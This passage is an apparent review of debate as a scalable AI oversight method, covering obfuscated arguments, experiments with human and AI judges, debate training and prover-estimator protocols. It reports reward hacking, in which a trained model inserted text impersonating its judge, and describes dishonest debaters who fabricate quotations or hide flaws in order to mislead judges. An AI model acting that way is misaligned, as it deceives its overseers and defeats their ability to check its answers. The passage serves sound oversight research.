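The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the number is not prime. If the judge checks ten of the 1,000 statements at random, all ten will be true 99% of the time, as they would be in a sound argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. This is the practical problem behind the conclusion that bounded debaters can establish only claims in MA.

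Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a primality proof, so failing to find a mistake is weak evidence that none exists if finding it requires factoring, but strong evidence if it only requires checking the proof. They were more worried by the physics debates, because they believed that for all the questions they were studying, a dishonest debater could produce an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them already had around 30 claims each when less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict.

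This evidence consists of worked examples from a small team that had not systematically shown them to other experts, who might have found the flaws. The examples show that the problem can arise in an ordinary subject, without any cryptography, but not how often it would arise with trained models.

### Hidden stories and weak baselines

Many early experiments with language models used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge saw only their arguments and some verified quotations. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

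*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) reviews these results. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when members of a university debating team argued. Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the same trend for a model trained to debate. But in 2024 a Google DeepMind team got much weaker results on questions that didn't involve a text hidden from the judge.

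The hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about the theorems because their judges lack information rather than computing power. A judge in the theorems can read the whole question but needs the debaters to guide it through a computation it could never finish alone. A judge in the experiments could get the missing information by reading the story for about half an hour, or from a debater who quotes the decisive sentence. Researchers can use a weaker model as the judge instead, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that such a judge may reason too poorly about the arguments to give a useful training signal.

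Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a win over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. High accuracy alone is little evidence of oversight, because a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will usually be right. They therefore measure how much better an AI scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems, they gave calculators to some debaters but not to the judge. The advantage of arguing for the true answer was largest under debate, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

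### People judging AI debates

Two recent experiments asked people to judge debates between AI systems, and both found that debate helped. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The AI systems had reference sources for their arguments, so part of their advantage over the judges was again access to information.

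Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments, with 507 people, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, without privileged access to the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

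The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not impressive. Of the 92 people, 38 were right at first and 53 were right afterwards, and random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The low starting point also left more room to improve. In another part of the study, participants read debates before discussing them in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the discussion itself did not raise accuracy further. The accuracy of majority votes rose more, from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them.

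A person would have done better still by just asking an AI. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the weaker AI judges in the same study, chose the right answer about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. Debate can still be useful, since the purpose of oversight is to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong or dishonest. But it has to be compared with deferring to an AI as well as with unaided judgment.

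*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

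### AI judges who can see the whole question

Debate has helped AI judges less consistently than human judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and hid only the correct answer from the judge. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising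 correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
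| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate did not help. A gap in problem-solving ability was not enough. This is only a promising hypothesis, because it rests on five pairings. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

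These tasks are closer to the theorems because the judge's disadvantage is in ability. But they cover only the easiest kind of debate, since a critic can refute a faulty program by naming one input on which it fails. This may be why rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that, in theory, longer debates should help only with problems higher up the polynomial hierarchy.

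### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments had existing models debate, but the 2018 proposal was to train models through debate. A model trained to win a judge's approval may learn to fool the judge instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an opponent prevents this.

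In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played Alice, who solved each problem. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether her final answer was right without seeing the reference answers. In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the debate, it also read a critique by Bob, who was played by the same model and gained whatever Alice lost.

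Without Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the reference answers raised accuracy to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The higher peak is a modest gain, and the stability probably matters more, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

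Training also seemed to stabilize, which the theory of cross-examination does not guarantee. Kenton and colleagues compared players from different stages of training in this simpler debate and saw no clear cycles.

Bob often won by bad means. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The successful runs limited him to 150 words, which may also stop him from explaining subtle errors. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, but they still count his tricks among the method's main weaknesses.

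The judge also had a harder task than in the theorems, where the judge checks a single disputed step. Here the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. A judge who accepted Bob's objection might therefore have to solve the whole problem alone.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then let each side pick its best attempt from a growing number of these samples. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but letting the critic pick its best critique as well made no measurable difference.

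Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that critics that had not been trained alongside Alice did not improve on the baseline. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 questions, and the group suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to fool an ordinary one.

### Is a lie harder to tell than to refute?

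None of these experiments measured how much computation it takes to lie compared with refuting the lie, but some bear on whether true claims are more persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had them argue for and against those views. The models won more often when they defended their stated views. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's stated view as better. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment tests whether sincerity helps, not whether truth does. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns.

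The mathematics experiments were less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately with the reference answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. So a debater can deceive a weak enough judge with little effort, and the honest side needs at least a chance to respond.

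### A first attempt at recursive debate

The experiments with trained models used one solution and one or two replies, but obfuscated arguments are a danger mainly in recursive debates, which keep breaking claims into smaller ones. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on a recursive protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The task was again reading comprehension, but this time the model that judged claims could see the passage.

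The models did not learn to play the debate game. One model had to break a claim into sub-claims, but these often had little to do with the original claim. The other had to estimate how likely each sub-claim was to be true. The smallest model's estimates stayed around 60% accurate, and the larger models did not improve steadily either.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested only small models and shallow debates. They also did not measure obfuscation. They suggest getting models to produce coherent sub-claims and reliable probabilities before testing them on deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

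## Recursive debate when flaws are hard to find

Recursive debates, in which Alice repeatedly splits her claim and the debaters pursue only one of the sub-claims, are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. The transcript protocol avoids this problem, but Alice must write out every step in a form that a person could judge, which may make the argument far longer than the AI's own reasoning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before developers can rely on it.

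### One oracle for people and one for the AI

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving model the gap between the two kinds of reasoning with two oracles, one for human judgement and one for the heuristics that the AI has learned. Each answers a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no", the AI's oracle gives the same answer, and it can also answer "yes" or "no" to further questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that people could follow the reasoning behind any of the AI oracle's answers if somebody expanded it into enough small steps.

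Suppose an AI called Alice traces a fault in a power station in 1,000 steps. Each step relies on her heuristics, and justifying it to an engineer takes another 1,000 steps, so the full argument has a million. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out only her original 1,000 steps, and her opponent Bob names one that he says is wrong. Alice expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob names one of these, and the judge asks an engineer about it. The debaters have written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four layers, they would write 4,000 instead of a trillion.

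The method fails at Bob's first choice. In the transcript protocol, he can work out the right answer at every step, but here the AI's oracle may return "I don't know" for all 1,000 of Alice's steps, and she can still write "yes" or "no" for each. If exactly one of her answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding the error, which brings the total back to a million. The factoring example from Barnes and Christiano shows that a liar can easily construct such an argument.

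### Questions with a planted answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving first looked for a way to show that Alice was bluffing. If she claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of a large number, Bob can choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. He knows the factors, a kind of hidden answer called a trapdoor, so he can prove it if the copy answers falsely.

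This works only if Bob can produce questions of the relevant kind together with their answers, and if Alice can't tell them from questions that arise in real debates. For some kinds of question, Bob can't meet the first condition. Suppose the task is to take a given text and find a second one such that the cryptographic hash of the two together is all zeros. Bob can't plant an answer, because finding such a pair is infeasible even if he chooses both texts. If the target string is instead part of the question, planting is easy, because Bob can pick both texts, compute their hash and make the result the target.

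Bob could always plant an answer if the rules let him reverse the test. He would pick a question and a candidate answer, and if the candidate failed the test, he would ask for an answer that fails it. But reversing the test can make an easy question intractable. For example, it is easy to find a route of at most a given length through a road network, but NP-hard to find one that is longer than a given length and visits no place twice. An honest Alice with limited computing power would fail such questions too.

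A reader raised the further difficulty that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know the factors. That answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as the original, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had no useful way to formalise that similarity.

### Bob estimates instead of pointing

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a different protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the problem to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the author may know no better than the reviewer where they are. The reviewer can still estimate the chance that each part is wrong.

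Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to fail together.
4. The judge compares these with Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
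5. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she says Bob is wrong, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and the judge compares Bob's probability with that answer.

In the factoring example, Bob says that exactly one of Alice's 1,000 ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, which fits his view that the number is not prime. Alice must now pick a range on which he is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will almost certainly pick a range without one, where Bob's 99.9% estimate that it contains no factor is off by only 0.1 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, his error falls to about one in a million, so she gains almost nothing.

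### Stability

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth, and the judge randomly marks the sub-claims "true" or "false" according to his probabilities. The argument has stability value ρ if the combined result is wrong with probability at most ρε, however Bob correlates his errors. A lower ρ means a more stable argument, and ρ is at least 1 for any argument that depends on its sub-claims.

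For example, suppose a claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong. Bob could say that there is a 4% chance that a random quarter of them is wrong. His error is then one percentage point for each supporting paper but four points for the conclusion. He can't make this ratio any larger, so the value is 4.

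Stability prevents Bob from hiding a large error in many small ones. Suppose the claim about the papers is true but Bob gives it only a 60% chance, an error of 40 points. If his probabilities for the papers are inconsistent with 60%, Alice collects a reward for the mismatch. If they are consistent, he must be wrong by at least 10 points about some paper, and Alice moves the debate to it. Bob can cut his error to a quarter of its size each round, but the stakes quadruple, so his potential loss stays the same. In the last round, the person's answer reveals any remaining error.

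The first version's main theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision fixed by redefining stability. The old definition considered only a Bob whose estimate for each sub-claim stays close to the truth even after he learns how the earlier ones turned out. It left out a Bob who gives a 1% chance that all the evidence fails together. He is off by one percentage point about each piece alone, but after the first piece fails, he is completely wrong about the rest. Enough independent evidence could make errors shrink from one level to the next under the old definition, but errors never shrink under the new one, because evidence that fails together 1% of the time makes the conclusion fail 1% of the time too.

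### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems cover problems where both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof of polynomial length that a person could check in full. If checking the proof requires no human judgement, these are the problems in both NP and coNP. The proof may be too long to write out in practice, so the debaters explore only one path through it.

Completeness guarantees an honest Alice a minimum expected payoff if she can answer every sub-claim in her argument. If the argument has d levels and stability value ρ, and the final stake is 1, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much he computes.

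The soundness guarantee limits Alice's average payoff over many questions. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps this average below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error allowance. With q sub-claims at each level and questions of length n, Bob's program needs about q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² operations, each of which may query a copy of Alice.

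Together, these bounds mean that Alice benefits from honesty at an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob gives his best response. If at most a fraction ε of the questions lack a stable argument, and at most a fraction ε lack one that Alice can answer throughout, she is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of all the questions. This bound is an average over the questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer to any particular one.

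The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and corrects them repeatedly until no test remains by which Alice could tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, which keeps Bob's program fairly small. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody could feasibly compute, so a developer would have to hope that training finds a good enough Bob. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In an experiment with small models, Guan and Hou updated Bob five times as often as Alice, but Alice's behaviour hardly differed from the untrained model's.

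### Two arguments with about a million parts

The bounds are weak for an ordinary calculation. Suppose a transcript has 2^20 steps, about a million, and Alice splits it in half at each level. The whole is right only if both halves are. Bob can assign probability ε to only the first half being wrong and ε to only the second half being wrong, so the conclusion is wrong with probability 2ε and the stability value is 2. After 20 levels, a single step is left, and an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/2^21, about one two-millionth of the final stake.

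For training to reward honesty, Bob's error allowance must be smaller than this margin. Even if it is equal to the margin, the bound on his work is

2 × 2^6 × 20² × 2^42 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17

operations, leaving out constant factors and the factor n. Checking every step would take only about a million, so the transcript protocol is far cheaper.

A more stable argument gives much better figures. Suppose every claim rests on five true sub-claims and holds if most of them are true. Three sub-claims must fail before the claim fails, so the stability value is 5/3. An argument with nine levels covers 5^9 basic claims, about two million. Honest Alice's margin is now about 1/165, and the bound on Bob's work falls to about 4 × 10^11 operations.

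That is still nearly 200,000 times the number of basic claims. With the same factors left out, an argument must have about 35 levels, and some 3 × 10^24 basic claims, before Bob does less work than checking everything would take. These calculations use the theorem's upper bound, and a trained Bob might need much less computation. But the theorem alone doesn't show that Bob saves any work on an argument of realistic size.

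### Choosing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that removes most of this burden. Bob gives no probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob finds that the stability value of her argument is above a preset limit, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

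Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are sound and support her claim. If most of the 99 actually don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking one of those. If she relies on only 50 papers, she may be wrong about just one, and his chance falls to 2%. In general, Bob follows a lie from one level to the next with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate of d levels catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice who makes no mistakes always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate until a lie would almost certainly have been caught. The table shows how many debates would catch a lie with 99% probability, using a stability value ρ of 4 for a two-thirds majority.

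| How each claim depends on its sub-claims | Stability value | Levels | Basic claims | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves must be right | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.8 million |
| Majority of 5, all true | 5/3 | 9 | 1,953,125 | 455 |
| Majority of 99, two thirds true | 4 | 3 | 970,299 | 293 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 576,000 |

A person answers at most one question per debate, so with the two-thirds majority, 293 questions replace nearly a million. For the halved transcript, Bob is in effect choosing a half by coin toss, which is no better than checking steps at random.

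The new protocol also requires less of Bob. A reader of a post about the earlier protocol had asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, and that the guarantee would fail against an Alice who knew more. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are true. A lying Alice gains nothing from knowing more than he does. Following the rules honestly is also each side's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

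Honest mistakes remain a problem. If Alice is wrong about 1% of the basic claims she has to defend, she will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. A judge who took a single loss as proof of a lie would reject most true claims.

### A limit on any such protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on a given argument if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions. If every level of the argument has a stability value of at least ρ, and no two basic claims rest on the same question, a judge who wants to be right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 · ρ^d questions, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. For the halved transcript, this minimum is slightly over a million questions.

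The count includes the answers that Bob predicts for himself, so the transcript protocol is no exception, even though its judge asks only one question. Single-prover proofs have a similar trade-off. The computations that Chen and colleagues can check keep their result when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and they have a stability value of at most 1/ε.

Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the limit. First, Bob may be able to solve the same problems as Alice, and a cleverer protocol might use this ability to narrow the search. Second, a protocol could assume some structure in human judgement instead of treating it as a black box. They consider it implausible that the algebra behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to human judgement, but a weaker assumption about how people judge might still help.

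### Which claims this adds

Neither protocol reaches a new complexity class. If the full argument has polynomial length, the transcript protocol can already settle the claim in polynomial time. Recursion can reduce the work to a lower power of n, which decides whether a debate is practical. It therefore adds claims whose full argument is too long to write out or repeat, but which rest on so much evidence at each level that no small part of it decides the result. One example could be a conclusion drawn from a large scientific literature that isn't evenly divided.

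Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim. Irving points out that without this condition, one could make any argument look stable by extending it to a polynomial over a finite field, as in the sum-check protocol, even though Alice could not feasibly compute the polynomial's values.

Plentiful evidence may also be less independent than it looks. If many papers rely on the same faulty dataset, they will all be wrong, and a judge who checks them one at a time may not notice the shared source. According to a calculation in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

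The protocols reject true claims if the only arguments for them fail when any single step fails. The argument that each of a contract's 10,000 passages is harmless has a stability value of 10,000. An input-by-input argument that no 100-bit input makes a program give a bad output has a value of about 10^30. For this reason, Beth Barnes, who had first described obfuscated arguments, objected that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples she started with. She noted that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because Alice gains nothing by lying when her argument is unstable.

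Some of these losses don't matter much. Computers can check formal proofs, however fragile, and ordinary debate settles the claim about the contract if Bob can easily find a harmful passage. The serious losses are true claims that depend on a long chain of expert reasoning, where a person couldn't check the whole chain but an expert would quickly notice a bad link. Nobody has found the protocol Barnes would like, which would accept such chains when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, and reject them when they could not.

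It is also unclear how many true claims lack a stable argument. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, suggests testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge wouldn't. The debaters would have to argue from a sense of which proofs are natural, and Pfau doesn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

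## Limits on what the judge can read and get right

A debate can fail because of the judge, even with a stable argument and an able opponent. The theorems assume that the judge can use any polynomial amount of time and memory, and most also assume that it answers the last question correctly. A real person reads only a small part of a long debate, forgets much of it, and consistently gets some questions wrong. Debate works surprisingly well when the judge reads or remembers very little, but consistent errors are a much harder problem.

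### Reading 23 bits about a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. The definition assumes that the debaters play optimally and can write as much as they like, and that the judge uses no randomness.

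Suppose the question is a string of a million 0s and 1s, and Alice claims that the number of 1s is odd.

1. Alice writes down, for every position, whether the number of 1s up to that point is odd or even.
2. Bob names a position where her entry is wrong, which takes 20 bits. If her last entry contradicts her own claim, he names that one.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, Alice's entry at that position, her entry just before it, and the string's own bit there. The judge then checks whether the three bits fit together.

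The judge reads 23 bits in total. This is the transcript protocol again, and it works for any calculation a circuit can do. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob names, and three more for that gate's value and its two inputs.

Problems in PSPACE may not have circuits of polynomial size, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a second layer of error-pointing. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length, in which Bob may already point to errors by halving. Alice then writes out every step of the quick test that the judge would otherwise run on the whole debate to pick the winner, and Bob names a step she got wrong. The test has a circuit with at most n^k gates for some fixed k, so the judge reads at most k · log₂ n + 3 bits. A third layer would save nothing, because the judge's remaining work is little more than looking up those bits.

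The converse also holds. A judge who reads a · log₂ n bits could look at fewer than n^a different places, counting every value those bits could take. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can then list where the judge looks next and how it decides. Debates in which the number of bits the judge reads grows like log n therefore settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm a note of polynomial length, in this case the table, which must be the same for all questions of a given size.

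When every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least around 20 bits. The proven maximum depends on the size of the judge's test, although the paper's conclusion says the judge reads around 20 bits however complex the problem is.

| Gates in the judge's test | Most bits the judge has to read |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |
| 10^18 | 63 |

The minimum number of bits the judge must read comes from counting the positions it can reach. A judge who reads only 19 bits can reach at most 524,287 positions across all possible runs, so it never checks some positions in the string, and changing one of them would change the right answer. Letting the judge toss coins lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

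The true figure for the odd-or-even claim is therefore between 20 and 23 bits. Proving a slightly higher minimum for some problem in NP would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If the judge had to read log₂ n + 6 bits for a problem, which is 26 for a million-bit question, then every circuit for that problem would need at least 8n gates, because a smaller circuit would let the judge read less. The best bound that the paper cites for a specific problem is about 5n, although theorists expect many NP problems to need more than polynomially many gates. This approach can't separate P from NP on its own, because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size n^k can check the certificates for any given NP problem. The judge therefore never needs more than k · log₂ n + 3 bits, and the method can't show that the problem needs more than n^k gates.

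The judge has to read more when a step calls for human judgement. Naming one passage in a million still takes only 20 bits, but a person then has to read the passage, and a 500-word passage is about 24,000 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgement changes their results, and whether debaters with limited computing power could achieve the same savings.

### Revealing facts is not enough

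The savings depend on letting Alice make claims that summarise many facts, such as a running count. In the main model of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), debaters can only reveal single facts about the world, and the judge will hear at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and win, but if it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

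The odd-or-even claim is a worst case for this kind of debate. After seeing 999,999 bits, the judge still considers both answers equally likely. Neither debater can make an intermediate claim, such as "odd after 500,000 bits", for the opponent to attack. Kovařík and Carey thought that such higher-level claims would be critical to debate's success.

In their model, a dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the opponent's case, which the opponent must spend a turn resolving with an equally unlikely fact. Enough of these exchanges use up the judge's patience. Their paper suggests a simple warning sign: if swapping the order of speakers would change the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

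### One prover who says little

A single prover can't save the judge nearly as much reading as a debate can, and it can't save many questions to a black box either. Suppose the prover claims that the million-bit string contains no 1s, when it actually contains exactly one. A judge who picks positions at random has to read two thirds of them to have a two-in-three chance of finding the 1. In a debate, Bob names its position and the judge reads 21 bits.

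In 1998 Goldreich and Håstad proved that if the judge and a single prover exchange c bits in total, a coin-tossing algorithm can settle the same problem without the prover, in time that grows exponentially with c and polynomially with n. With 20 bits there are only about a million possible conversations, few enough for a computer to consider all of them. So if c grows no faster than log n, the prover can help the judge settle only problems in BPP, the class that the judge could settle alone.

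The judge might instead ask long questions and get short answers. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson showed in 2002 that if a prover can establish "yes" answers by sending b bits, then "no" answers also have an interactive proof, with a fixed number of rounds and complexity that is exponential only in b. If about log n bits were enough for 3-SAT, all of coNP would have fixed-round proofs of polynomial complexity, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A few short answers therefore probably can't replace a long certificate.

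Debate would also lose its power if the debaters could write only log n bits, because the judge could then explore the whole game tree alone in polynomial time. Such debates settle only problems in P. The judge can read so little and still settle harder problems because the debaters write far more than the judge reads.

The judge can read even less if only bits of the debate count toward the limit, not bits of the question. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in 1993 that a judge who tosses about log n coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Their proof relies on the kind of encoding used in probabilistically checkable proofs, so it applies only when the debaters can write out the judge's test in full. The error-pointing protocol needs only unencoded text.

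### A judge with almost no memory

A judge with constant memory can store only a fixed number of bits, however long the question and the debate are. It can look back at the question, but it hears the debate only once. Without coin tosses, such a judge can use a public debate to settle only the problems it could have solved alone with the same kind of memory.

Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz worked out how much secret coin tosses help.

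| The judge's secret coin tosses | What Alice sees of Bob's messages | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Those it could settle alone |
| A fixed number | Everything | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Nothing | At least PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Some of them | At least EXP |

The result for P starts from a judge who can keep a fixed number of fingers on different places in the question. Such a judge can settle every problem in P through public debate. A judge with constant memory can follow only one finger, so Alice calls out the symbol under each finger and the judge secretly chooses one to follow. With five fingers, the judge catches a lie at least a fifth of the time. If the debaters repeat the debate 20 times and Alice has to lie every time, her chance of never being caught is about 1%.

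Hiding Bob's messages helps because Alice can't adjust the rest of her text to the part he has challenged. The class in the last row is the same as the class for refereed games in which a polynomial-time judge sends private messages. However, the last two results set no limit on the length of the debate, while a person with a poor memory also has limited time.

### Answers that are wrong every time

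When people's answers merely vary, the judge can ask more people, with the extra sampling that doubly-efficient debate already involves. This doesn't help if nearly everybody gives the same wrong answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats such systematic errors as the main concern, because random ones should cancel out over training. Its safety argument therefore requires that people have a low rate of systematic error and that any model standing in for them adds little error of its own. The sketch leaves open how low these rates must be.

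No protocol can correct every systematic error. Suppose people would call a contract clause harmless whether or not it is, and the judge can learn about clauses only from people and debaters. A liar can say whatever an honest debater would say if the opposite were true, so the judge can't tell whether the clause is harmless.

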